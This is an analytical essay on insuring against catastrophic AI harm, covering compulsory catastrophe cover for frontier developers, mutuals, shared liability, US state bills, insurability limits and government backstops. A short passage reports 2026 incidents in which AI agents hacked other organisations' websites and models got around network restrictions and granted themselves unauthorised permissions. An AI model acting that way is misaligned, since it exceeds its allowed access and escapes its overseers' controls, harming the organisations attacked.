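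The study by Trout and colleagues includes a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage, which could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. Rosanes points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this is a scenario, not a forecast. Trout and colleagues assumed the size of the damage and relied on earlier studies of cyberattacks for the wider effects. They did not estimate how likely such a disaster is, which an insurer would need to know to set a premium. The expected direct damage is $1 billion a year if the annual chance is 1 in 100, but $10 million a year if it is 1 in 10,000.

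### After agents broke into other systems

In 2026 AI agents hacked into other organisations' websites. Anthropic also disclosed in its share offering that models had got around network restrictions and given themselves unauthorised permissions. Insurers should have treated these incidents as warnings, as they would a dangerous rise in pressure at a chemical plant.

The visible response so far has mostly been about policy wording. ISO is considering more optional exclusions, this time for agents. Its existing exclusion defines generative AI by its ability to create content, so an insurer and a customer could easily disagree about whether it applies to an agent that breaks into a network. Marsh opposes blanket exclusions but accepts that agents create some "genuinely novel exposures" that insurers, brokers and clients will have to manage together.

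No insurer is publicly known to have made a frontier developer delay a model, restrict an agent or change its security after these incidents. Insurers may have asked for changes in private, but they don't have much leverage. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $300 million in just over two days, so if its insurer threatened to cancel a $300 million policy unless it postponed a release for a month, the developer would probably give up the policy.

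An insurance policy can matter beyond the amount it would pay out if others insist that a developer have one. Developers buy specialist cover partly to reassure investors and regulators, who may take it as a sign that an outsider has examined the risk. An insurer's refusal to provide cover could then embarrass a developer, particularly during a share offering.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's new AI task force, has suggested that insurers could also strengthen the voluntary safety agreement between the government and AI companies. If staff reported a safety problem under that agreement, an insurer might sometimes be able to refuse directors' and officers' cover. Executives who could lose their own savings might well take such a report more seriously, but they might also discourage staff from writing one, as lawyers already do after computer break-ins.

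## Compulsory catastrophe cover for frontier AI developers

A frontier developer that dislikes its insurer's demands can drop the policy. If the law required cover, a developer that lost its insurer would have to stop work, just as a petrol station in Michigan could not operate without insurance. Cristian Trout proposed a law like this for AI in 2024 and again in 2025, and his case for it seems to be the most detailed.

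Trout has a professional interest in compulsory cover. By January 2026 he was a research fellow at AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, and he has also consulted for it (Trout, Dattani and Kvist, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*). He says he finished the 2025 research before he joined. AIUC might not sell any of the cover he proposes, because a mutual or an insurance pool would provide it, but the law would probably increase demand for AIUC's tests and standards.

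### Liability borrowed from nuclear power

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) based the outline of the first version of his proposal on the Price-Anderson Act. A frontier developer would be liable to the public for any "Critical AI Occurrence", meaning an event that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic loss. The law could identify these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

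Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongly caused the harm or failed to limit it. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer and not, for example, from a bank that had used the model. The law would cap the developer's total liability and require the developer to insure against it.

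Trout argues that the cap need not favour developers. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap set well above a developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make it bear more liability than it does now. He adds that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He also thinks that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less work without making them more careful, though he doesn't show how he arrived at that figure. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that the nuclear cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the harm.

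Trout gives several reasons for making the insurance compulsory. Developers may be judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages they owed. The most successful developers are also likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because more cautious ones hold back. A premium replaces an uncertain future loss with a yearly bill that developers must pay even if they are optimistic about the risk. Requiring every developer to buy cover also prevents the insurer from ending up with only the worst risks.

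### Why near misses count

Including events that only could have been catastrophic seems odd, because liability normally requires a victim. Trout's short paper doesn't explain how such a claim would work, but the rule would matter most when an event did a little harm and could have done much more. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a water company's control system and an engineer shuts it out in time. The company spends $5 million on checks and repairs. Under ordinary law, it might have to prove that the developer was negligent to recover that money. If the event counted as a Critical AI Occurrence, the developer's catastrophe insurer would owe the $5 million without proof of negligence.

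Covering harmful near misses as well as catastrophes would give the insurer more events to study. If each of five developers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of a harmful near miss every year, the insurer should expect ten near misses and only 0.1 catastrophes over twenty years. It would pay a claim about every two years, often enough to justify keeping investigators on staff.

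A near miss that harms nobody would still produce no claim, so the insurer would hear of it only if the law or the policy made developers report it. Developers would also dispute whether an event "easily could have" caused harm. Engineers might say the safeguards had worked whether they stopped an attack with an hour to spare or a minute.

### A narrow mandate with a high limit

In his 2025 article, Trout compares a mandate that he thinks would achieve little with one that he recommends:

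| | The mandate he rejects | The mandate he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, many of them small and frequent | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for failures of critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or widespread failures of AI agents |
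| Who may provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including a pure captive | Only insurers with a high rating, such as an A from AM Best, and no pure captives |
| Likely result | Several insurers compete | One mutual or joint underwriting association covers everyone |

Trout expects insurers to sell the first kind of cover readily, partly to collect claims data before their rivals do. But an insurer that plans to learn from claims has little reason to study a disaster in advance. He thinks insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Even if the law made them cover catastrophes, the low limit would give them little reason to prevent one. An insider told him that insurers might at best set up a working group. The largest companies, such as Google and Microsoft, would insure themselves through captives.

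No insurer offers the second kind, so someone would have to create one that does. Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they refused. An association run by insurers would charge more than a mutual and probably do less to prevent losses, but he considers it an excellent second best. In January 2026 he proposed that the government first endorse a voluntary mutual and consider compulsory cover only if that failed.

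A $2 billion policy is very large for an insurer, but not for the biggest developers. A developer worth $500 billion can already pay a $2 billion claim, so this policy would not correct a shortage of assets, which was Trout's first reason for compulsory insurance in 2024. It would just move the first $2 billion of the loss from the developer to the insurer, which creates some moral hazard. (A disaster could also destroy investors' confidence and most of the $500 billion, in which case the policy would at least pay some of the victims.)

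The case for the 2025 design therefore rests mainly on the other problems that Trout describes. Developers are racing each other for a huge market, their founders tend to be overconfident, and each developer is reluctant to pay for safety research that would also help its rivals. Liability alone can't solve this last problem, as a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI points out. An insurer that covered every developer could pay for the research and keep much of the benefit, as the factory mutuals did with research on lanterns and machine oil.

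### What the cover would cost

Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few of them might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of this cover, for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the policy limit. A policy with a $300 million limit would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit.

An annual premium of 6% to 10% of a $300 million limit would pay for one full claim every 10 to 17 years, before expenses. Nobody has shown that a developer would cause a catastrophe that often, so much of the premium would probably compensate the insurer for not knowing the odds.

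A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year could easily afford the higher premium of $30 million, which is 0.06% of its revenue, or what it earns in about five hours. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million. Even if the safest developer paid the lowest rate and the most dangerous paid the highest, the $80 million difference would be about fourteen hours' revenue. ANI's surcharges and discounts amount to roughly the same share of a reactor's revenue. A developer would hardly postpone an important release to save that much, so the insurer's power would come mainly from its ability to refuse cover.

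The supply of cover is a harder problem than its price. Trout warns that insurers may not offer much more than $500 million, a quarter of the limit he wants. A law that required $2 billion of cover before anyone could provide it would halt frontier development, which he calls a pyrrhic victory.

American law on space launches avoids this problem. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that launch companies must insure against claims from the public up to an amount set for each launch. That amount can't exceed $500 million or the most cover the world market offers at reasonable cost, whichever is less. A similar rule for AI would let developers keep working, but it would also let nervous insurers decide how much cover the law required. If insurers offered only $100 million, they would have little reason to inspect developers.

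The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld objects to strict liability for AI because of its cost, according to LexBlog. Liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own health insurance already covers, and customers pay for both through premiums and higher prices. Strict liability would make this duplication much more common, and he argues that the added safety might not be worth the extra cost. His objection is stronger against strict liability for every chatbot error than against Trout's narrow mandate, which would cost the developer only about 0.4% of revenue even at $200 million a year.

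### Shipowners' clubs

Shipowners solved a similar shortage of cover by insuring each other. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) describes how a British law of 1854 exposed them to claims for injured crew and damage to other people's property, which ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover. The owners set up the first mutual club in 1855. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They inspect ships, and they can raise fees or refuse cover for members who ignore their safety rules.

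A club pays smaller claims itself and shares any claim above about $10 million with the other clubs. Together they buy reinsurance for single claims of up to $3.1 billion, and they have agreed to share losses beyond that, up to about $9 billion. So mutuals can provide cover on the scale that Trout wants. But these clubs spread the cost over thousands of ships, and they can learn from the accidents that ships have every year.

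Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, health care and recruitment. Companies that sell or use AI systems would have to join if they were above a certain size, such as 10,000 hiring decisions a year. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover money from a member that had broken its rules. She suggests that each pool pay the first $50 million of a claim, that all three pools share the next $450 million, and that reinsurers cover the rest, which would be $300 million if a diagnostic system did $800 million of harm.

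These pools would have many more members than a mutual of frontier developers, and probably more frequent claims. They would be much better suited to covering harm from a biased hiring system or a faulty diagnostic tool than from a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, because hospitals and employers can do little about the dangers of the underlying model.

### Making developers pay for each other

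Developers could also share liability without sharing an insurer. Trout cites Benjamin Gil Friedman's 2025 paper, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. Under such a scheme, the other developers pay whatever part of a claim the responsible developer can't. If a developer with $20 billion caused $60 billion of harm, four others would owe $10 billion each.

That would give them a strong reason to watch it. At a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, halving the risk would save each of the four $5 million a year on average. In a mutual of five developers that shared a $2 billion claim equally, the same reduction would save each member only $200,000. But the larger stake is useful only if developers can inspect each other and force changes. Otherwise a careful developer would pay for a disaster caused by a rival it could not control, and that disaster might ruin several companies.

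The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would share liability more narrowly, among only the frontier developers that had contributed to the model responsible. It would make them strictly liable if the model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage in a year or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims could collect the full amount from any one of these developers, which could then seek a share from the others.

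If one developer released a base model, and a second developer with only $1 billion modified it and the result did $5 billion of damage, victims could collect $1 billion from the second developer and the remaining $4 billion from the first. This gives the first developer a reason to care about who gets its model. The bill doesn't cap liability, but it doesn't require insurance either, so the developers still might not have enough money to compensate victims. It also doesn't cover near misses, because liability starts only once the harm is catastrophic.

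### What the law requires now

As of October 2026, no jurisdiction seems to require frontier AI developers to carry catastrophe insurance. The European Parliament probably came closest to endorsing such a requirement when it passed a resolution in favour of compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, as Faure and Li (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Compulsory Insurance*. The resolution was not law, and it was aimed at operators rather than frontier developers. The European Union abandoned a separate proposal, its AI Liability Directive, in early 2025.

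American legislators have mostly chosen disclosure and audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American state bills with rules elsewhere and found that four measures kept recurring: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. These are the most relevant laws and bills:

| Measure | Status | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Developers report risks and safeguards, with penalties of up to $1 million for major incidents |
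| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature | Yearly audits by independent third parties |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Introduced in February 2026 | Protection from liability for developers that publish safety reports |
| A bipartisan federal bill | Proposed | Audits by licensed verifiers, with penalties of $1 million per violation |
| The Future of Life Institute's model bill | Published in 2026 for states to adopt | Strict liability without compulsory insurance |

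The Illinois summaries come from FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the federal proposal.

Audits could find many of the same faults as an insurer's inspections. But an auditor, like the Manchester boiler association's first inspectors, doesn't pay for the damage if a model it approved causes a disaster. CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers whose findings insurers could use, which would combine auditing with insurance.

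SB 3444 would leave insurers with much less liability to cover, because a developer that published the required reports would be liable for a disaster only if it had caused it intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) make the general point that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of their activities unless the law first makes them liable.

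A mandate in one country would also miss some foreign developers. It could cover those that sell there, but a model can do harm in countries where nobody sells it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers an international compensation scheme and describes rivalry between states as a major obstacle.

### Can an insurer judge one developer?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers could make AI companies safer. They expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers. Many AI incidents don't have to be reported, and victims may never learn that AI was involved. Most insurers lack the experts to examine a complicated system, and brokers and customers press them to keep their questions short. Insurers also don't know which safeguards work best. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect premiums to depend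 on a company's size and industry, which would give companies little reason to improve their safety.

Trout replies that data on AI are easier to get than data on reactors were in the 1950s, because testers can attack a live model cheaply. This is true of common failures, but no amount of such testing can show how often a model will help cause a catastrophe. He also argues that even crude premiums would help, because a developer that pays more as it deploys more has a reason to expand more slowly. But a premium of a fraction of one per cent of revenue would hardly slow any developer down.

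His better reply is that insurers can insist on safeguards without knowing the exact risk. Atkinson required sprinklers without calculating the odds of a fire, and an underwriter could likewise require a developer to isolate the computers on which it tests hacking agents. Schwarcz and Wolff are right that experts disagree about many AI safeguards, so a sensible insurer would start with the few that nearly everyone accepts and pay for research on the others.

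Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different markets. Competing cyber insurers keep their questions short because annoyed customers can go elsewhere, but a developer required to buy cover from a single insurer could not switch. That insurer could also afford to hire experts, since five premiums of $160 million each would bring in $800 million a year.

Schwarcz and Wolff prefer compulsory reporting, which they say would eventually give insurers better data too. They concede that regulators also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. A government could require both reports and insurance.

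A more serious difficulty is that a developer may replace its best model several times during one policy. Inspecting each model just before release would not be enough, because Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before releasing them. The insurer would need access during training and internal use, and the policy would have to cover accidents at those stages.

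### Five owners and a $2 billion claim

Five developers are too few to make losses predictable. If each pays a mutual $160 million a year for a $2 billion policy, one full claim uses up two and a half years of everyone's premiums. A full claim in the first year would leave the mutual $1.2 billion short. If the developer responsible had gone bankrupt, the other four would have to pay $300 million each to cover the shortfall. A fault shared by two developers' models could double the claim.

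The mutual could deal with this by building up capital before it opened, buying reinsurance, or charging members after an accident, as NEIL can. Any of these might work for $2 billion, because the members are rich. But the mutual would then be mostly a way for a few large companies to promise each other money, and reinsurers would have the same doubts about catastrophic AI risk as other insurers.

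Trout sees an advantage in having only a few large customers, because an insurer can study each one closely. This does make inspection easier, but it doesn't help spread the losses.

### Inspecting a competitor

Trout hopes developers would lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators lend staff to INPO. In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so an engineer could learn a lot at another utility's plant without helping his employer take its customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so an engineer who inspected a rival's unreleased model would learn what his employer most wants to know about its competitor.

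Even outside audits draw this objection. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told the Washington Examiner that the federal bill's audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. The mutual could reduce this risk by using permanent staff who are barred from working for a developer for some years after leaving, and by sharing only general lessons among its members. These limits would make borrowed engineers less useful, and the mutual would need to pay well enough to hire its own.

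Compulsory cover could also conflict with competition law. If only the mutual sold the required cover, members could shut down a rival by refusing to insure it. They could also agree to delay expensive safety measures and present this as a common standard. American insurers may not organise boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude developers arbitrarily, and Trout argues that no single member would control its board. But four established members might well agree that a fifth developer was too dangerous to insure, and a court would have trouble telling whether they were worried about safety or market share.

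An independent appeals panel would help, as would requiring the mutual to publish its reasons for refusing cover. Afroze wants legislators to give her pools explicit but limited protection from antitrust law, with regulators approving the fees and reviewing the safety standards. A joint underwriting association would avoid the worst conflict, because insurers would own it and would gain nothing from keeping a new developer out.

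### Lawyers, lobbyists and regulators

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to help developers avoid liability, as cyber insurers did through their lawyers. Strict liability would remove much of the benefit of this help, because victims would not have to prove carelessness. Insurers could still dispute whether the model caused the harm, which might be hard to prove after a cyberattack or an epidemic.

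A monopoly insurer would make strict liability more important. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company's conduct with its industry's usual standards. Trout points out that an insurer covering the whole industry could then keep claims down by keeping those standards low. It would want every developer to meet the standards, but would have less interest in research that might raise them.

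Insurers might also lobby for a lower cap or narrower liability. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side and that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured. Trout also cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. These answers are reasonable for ordinary accidents, where thousands of victims and their lawyers have an interest in the rules. But before the first AI catastrophe there would be no victims to lobby, and developers and their insurer would both want a lower cap.

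Trout calls the danger that private inspection would displace public regulation "a very warranted concern", but argues that the two can support each other. Companies accept private rules more readily if they fear public ones, and insurers sometimes lobby governments to adopt the safety measures they have developed, as they did with airbags. In Britain, however, private inspection of boilers probably delayed a public law. More recently, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, American regulators could have required companies to report cyberattacks twenty years earlier if they had not relied on insurers and others in the private sector to collect the data.

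A government could reduce this risk by requiring the insurer to send its inspection reports to a public agency. The agency would then keep some expertise of its own and notice if the reports became shorter.

### After twenty quiet years

Suppose the mandate has existed for twenty years and none of the five developers has caused a catastrophe. The insurer initially thought each developer's yearly risk was equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The chance of a hundred developer-years without a catastrophe is 37% at the higher risk and 90% at the lower one, so the insurer should now be 71% sure that the lower figure is right. If each policy has a $2 billion limit, the insurer's total expected claims fall from $55 million a year to about $36 million. Inspections that halve the risk still save it about $18 million a year, compared with $27.5 million at the start.

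Even this overstates what the insurer has learned, because it treats the models of year one and year twenty as equally dangerous. If only the past two years' models resemble the current ones, the insurer has just ten developer-years of relevant experience. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time is 90% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower one, so the insurer has learned almost nothing about which risk is correct. Fast change makes AI hard to price, and it also makes an old safety record a poor reason to stop inspecting.

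An insurer might stop inspecting anyway if it decided that the risk had been 1 in 10,000 all along, because it would then expect inspections to save only $500,000 a year. Trout presents it as an advantage that insurers will spend less on managing the risks if these prove negligible. But after twenty years without an accident, insurers could not tell whether a risk was negligible or serious, so they could not know whether spending less was sensible.

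A mutual might be especially tempted to inspect less, because the people who voted on its inspection budget would work for the companies it inspected. Each company could save money and avoid delays by voting for fewer inspections. The nuclear operators that own NEIL have a similar conflict of interest, but fear of another meltdown helps keep them careful. Fear of a public backlash might do the same for AI developers at first, but it would probably weaken as the technology became familiar.

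Compulsory cover and the lack of a competitor would help by keeping premiums coming in, as they do for ANI, but they would not force the insurer to spend the money on inspection. The mandate should therefore also set a minimum level of inspection, such as an examination of every new frontier model before the developer uses it internally. Similar legal requirements helped keep Hartford's engineers visiting boilers.

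The insurer could also practise for disasters that have not happened. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want an exercise for AI similar to the one that the US Treasury runs every year for terrorism. The Treasury invents a detailed attack and requires all but the smallest insurers of terrorism risk to calculate what they would lose. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

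The Treasury has run this exercise eleven times and doesn't need an attack to justify running it again. It would be a cheap way to remind an AI insurer what it had promised to cover. But it measures how much a disaster would cost without estimating how likely one is or checking anyone's safeguards, so an insurer could complete the form every year while its inspectors did less and less.

That would be hard for outsiders to notice, because the developers would still hold insurance certificates. *LawAI Research Notes I*, a research memo, warns that companies could market a policy as evidence of safety even if the insurer barely monitored them, and might release riskier models because someone else would bear part of the loss. A public agency could test the inspectors by secretly planting a known fault in a system and checking whether they found it. That test would give a result every year, unlike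 a count of catastrophes.

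## Losses too large, too correlated or too final to insure

An insurer can cover only the losses it has the money to pay, however carefully it inspects. Trout proposes a compulsory AI policy with a limit of about $2 billion, but the worst disasters could cost hundreds or thousands of times as much. Someone else would bear the rest, and might have much less reason to watch the developers.

### When insurers will take a risk

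Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re published the best-known criteria of insurability in 1982. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense them to six:

1. Losses happen by chance.
2. The insurer can estimate how likely and how large they are.
3. Losses are independent, so the total becomes more predictable as the insurer sells more policies.
4. The largest possible loss has a ceiling.
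5. The customer will pay a premium that the insurer will accept.
6. Customers don't cause losses on purpose, or become much more careless once they have cover.

Insurers don't apply such lists strictly. They began covering reactors in 1957 with no reliable estimate of the odds.

The criteria also depend partly on the insurer. Berliner and Bühlmann (1986), in *Subjective determination of limits of insurability on the grounds of strategic planning*, connect the limits with a company's own plans. A $300 million claim could ruin a small insurer but cost a large reinsurer only part of a year's profit. Insurers also differ in what they know. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, begins with the result from computer theory that one machine can generate a sequence of numbers no simpler machine can distinguish from a random one. Similarly,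 a fire that looks like bad luck to one insurer may look predictable to another that employs engineers.

So "uninsurable" often means only that no insurer wants a risk at today's prices. Some obstacles are much harder to remove.

### Four obstacles

An insurer might turn down a catastrophe for any of four reasons, and each needs a different remedy:

| Obstacle | Reactor accident | Fault in a widely used AI model | Engineered pandemic | Human extinction |
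|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss exceeds insurers' capital | In the worst cases | Possibly | Very likely | Yes |
| Many policies have to pay at once | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can estimate the chance | Rough estimates exist | Few past failures to learn from | Yes, if the release is deliberate | Yes |
| Nobody is left to claim or pay | No | No | Only if it kills nearly everyone | Yes |

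Some disasters could cost more than insurers have the capital to pay. The Fukushima accident did at least 400 times as much damage as American Nuclear Insurers would pay for one US site. After the September 11 attacks, which cost insurers more than $30 billion, the Geneva Association warned them to consider the largest possible loss as well as the largest probable one, according to World Insurance Report's *The limits of insurability*. Cutler and Zeckhauser's *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* explains that reinsurance lets an insurer pass on a concentrated risk. But reinsurers can run out of money too. In an essay for Noema, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, the developer would owe $10 trillion.

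Claims that arrive together can bankrupt an insurer. An insurer might have 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim over their AI system. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year and almost never more than 25. If every customer uses the same model and only a fault in that model can cause a claim, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is $10 million a year in both cases, but an insurer with $50 million would survive only if the failures were independent.

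Leung and colleagues compare such a fault with a hurricane. Insurers can measure a storm's strength, but a bad update could reach every customer at once, and there is no obvious scale for its severity. They reviewed public information about 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that covers the combined losses from one model's failure. Policy limits cap what insurers can lose, since a thousand policies with $1 million limits can't cost more than $1 billion. Leung and colleagues therefore overstate the insurers' problem when they call the possible loss unbounded because the number of customers keeps growing. Insurers can also cover customers of different models, and customers can keep a second model ready, but these measures are of limited help when three developers supply most of the market.

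This obstacle is mostly absent for reactors, because victims claim on one policy for each site, but it does apply to pandemics, which cause claims on life, health and business policies in many countries at once.

Records of past epidemics can't show how likely an engineered pandemic is, because that depends on whether somebody decides to make and release a pathogen. Tran argues that both the probability and the severity of AI risks are indeterminate. An insurer could still sell a small policy against such risks at a high price, but selling a large one would be reckless.

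Extinction is the only disaster that always leaves no one to collect on a policy, and more capital or better data would not change that. An insurer could promise a quadrillion dollars in the event of human extinction and collect premiums every year without ever paying a claim, so it would have no financial reason to inspect anything.

### A loss without a ceiling

For some kinds of disaster, a few enormous losses make up much of the total. Statisticians call the distribution of these losses heavy-tailed. For example, if every accident costs at least $1 billion, and the chance that it costs more than *x* billion dollars is 1/*x*, then one accident in ten costs more than $10 billion and one in a hundred more than $100 billion.

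An insurer with a limit of *L* billion pays the whole loss or *L* billion, whichever is smaller. It always pays the first billion, and it pays each further billion only if the loss gets that far. Adding up those chances gives the average payment in billions:

average payment = 1 + ∫₁ᴸ (1/*x*) d*x* = 1 + ln *L*

| Policy limit | Average payment per accident | Chance that the loss exceeds the limit |
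|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $3.3 billion | 1 in 10 |
| $100 billion | $5.6 billion | 1 in 100 |
| $1 trillion | $7.9 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10 trillion | $10.2 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

Every tenfold increase in the limit adds another $2.3 billion, so no finite premium would be enough for a policy without a limit.

The main practical problem, though, is the capital an insurer needs, rather than the average payment. If an accident happens once in 1,000 years, a policy with a $100 billion limit costs only $5.6 million a year in expected claims, but the insurer needs to have $100 billion available. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that much money at risk, they would expect $5 billion a year, almost 900 times the expected claims. Insurers could charge less because they use the same capital to support many unrelated policies, but very few companies have $100 billion to commit.

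Real losses are also limited, because the world's wealth is finite. If no accident can cost more than $500 trillion, the average accident costs society $14.1 billion, of which $9.5 billion comes from the 1% of accidents that cost more than $100 billion. An insurer with a $100 billion limit pays only $1 billion of that $9.5 billion.

The limit affects which precautions the insurer will pay for. A plan to restore a hacked power grid faster might halve every loss above $200 billion. That would save society an average of $4.4 billion per accident, but the insurer would save nothing because each of those losses would still exceed its $100 billion limit. A safeguard that prevented a tenth of all accidents above $100 billion would save the insurer an average of $100 million and society about $950 million. The insurer therefore has about a tenth as much reason as society to prevent a disaster that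 would exceed its limit, and no reason to reduce the loss from one if it would still exceed the limit.

A developer is in a similar position once the harm exceeds its insurance and assets, as Weil points out in Noema. In *Insurance and Catastrophes*, Zeckhauser (1996) argues that even an insurer with infinite resources should leave its customer some of the risk when losses are high, because the customer's efforts may do the most to prevent a catastrophe. This advice suits a rich customer, but a bankrupt developer can't bear any more of the loss.

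### Government reinsurance

A government backstop is a state promise to pay, lend or reinsure when losses exceed what private insurers can bear. The American terrorism programme, which Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, describes as essentially reinsurance, currently has these terms:

- The Treasury Secretary must certify an act of terrorism, which has to cause more than $5 million of insured losses.
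- The government pays only if the industry's insured losses for the year pass $200 million.
- Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the programme.
- Above that deductible, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20%.
- Once the total reaches $100 billion in a year, neither owes any more.

Insurers pay no premium for this protection in advance, although the Treasury can recover some of its spending later through surcharges on commercial policies.

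An insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums has a $200 million deductible. If an attack costs it $700 million, it pays the deductible and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government pays the other $400 million. If stronger barriers around a building would have reduced the loss to $600 million, the insurer would have saved only $20 million and the government $80 million. The programme therefore weakens insurers' reason to limit very large attacks, though the deductible still gives them a good reason to prevent smaller ones.

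The insurers do most of the monitoring because they decide which buildings to cover and at what price. The Treasury collects data and runs its yearly exercise. Taxpayers bear much of a large loss, while officials who misjudge the risk lose none of their own money.

The main objection to a government backstop for AI is moral hazard. Leung and colleagues think a backstop would create more of it than any of the other five remedies they compare, which include pools, mutuals and catastrophe bonds. They say it would need deductibles and rules against free-riding. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments can't credibly promise to abandon victims or an important industry after a disaster. Companies already expect some help, so a formal programme that charged them or set conditions might make them more careful. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements,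 transparency rules and premiums as possible conditions of an AI backstop, which would have layers of coverage like those of the Price-Anderson Act.

This is a reasonable defence of a backstop that sets such conditions, but a much weaker defence of one like the terrorism programme, which charges nothing in advance. Tran also asks why the public should underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccines, doesn't clearly provide a public good. A government could answer that it is protecting the victims, but then it should recover what it can from the developers.

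The terrorism programme has never paid a claim, yet Congress extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it again and raise the certification threshold to $10 million in 2029, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). The Senate passed its own version in September. Both versions would run until 2034 but differ on important thresholds, according to Rosanes's *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (2026). A government can evidently maintain a promise to pay through more than twenty years without a claim. This is easier than keeping inspectors alert, because an unused promise costs very little each year.

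Leung and colleagues expect a similar programme for AI to come last among the remedies they compare, because no AI disaster has yet forced insurers and governments to create one.

### Charging for risks that nobody can insure

Trout would have the government deal with developers directly. Any company that trained a model above a certain size would have to join a federal indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. An agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts surveyed each year would estimate their likelihood. If the experts thought a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be $1 billion. Safeguards that halved the chance would save the developer $500 million, even though no private insurer could cover the loss.

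Experts might give careless or dishonest answers, so Trout would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. Experts earn a bonus for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 10,000, but the experts predicted on average that only 15% would. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69, and the opposite answer scores ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19.

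People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately considers the risk high expects others to underestimate how common that view is, and so expects an honest answer to score well. This works only if the expert believes that most others are answering honestly.

Developers would take part in the survey, although they would benefit from low estimates. Trout would survey mostly independent experts and could ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee. A developer could then lower its fee by lying only if it and its competitors agreed to lie for each other. He would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

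The surveyed experts would do most of the monitoring in this scheme. If they got the risk wrong, they would lose at most some of their bonuses, and the government would pay for the disaster. Trout thinks a survey would be cheaper than government inspections and would let developers share what they know about danger without revealing secrets.

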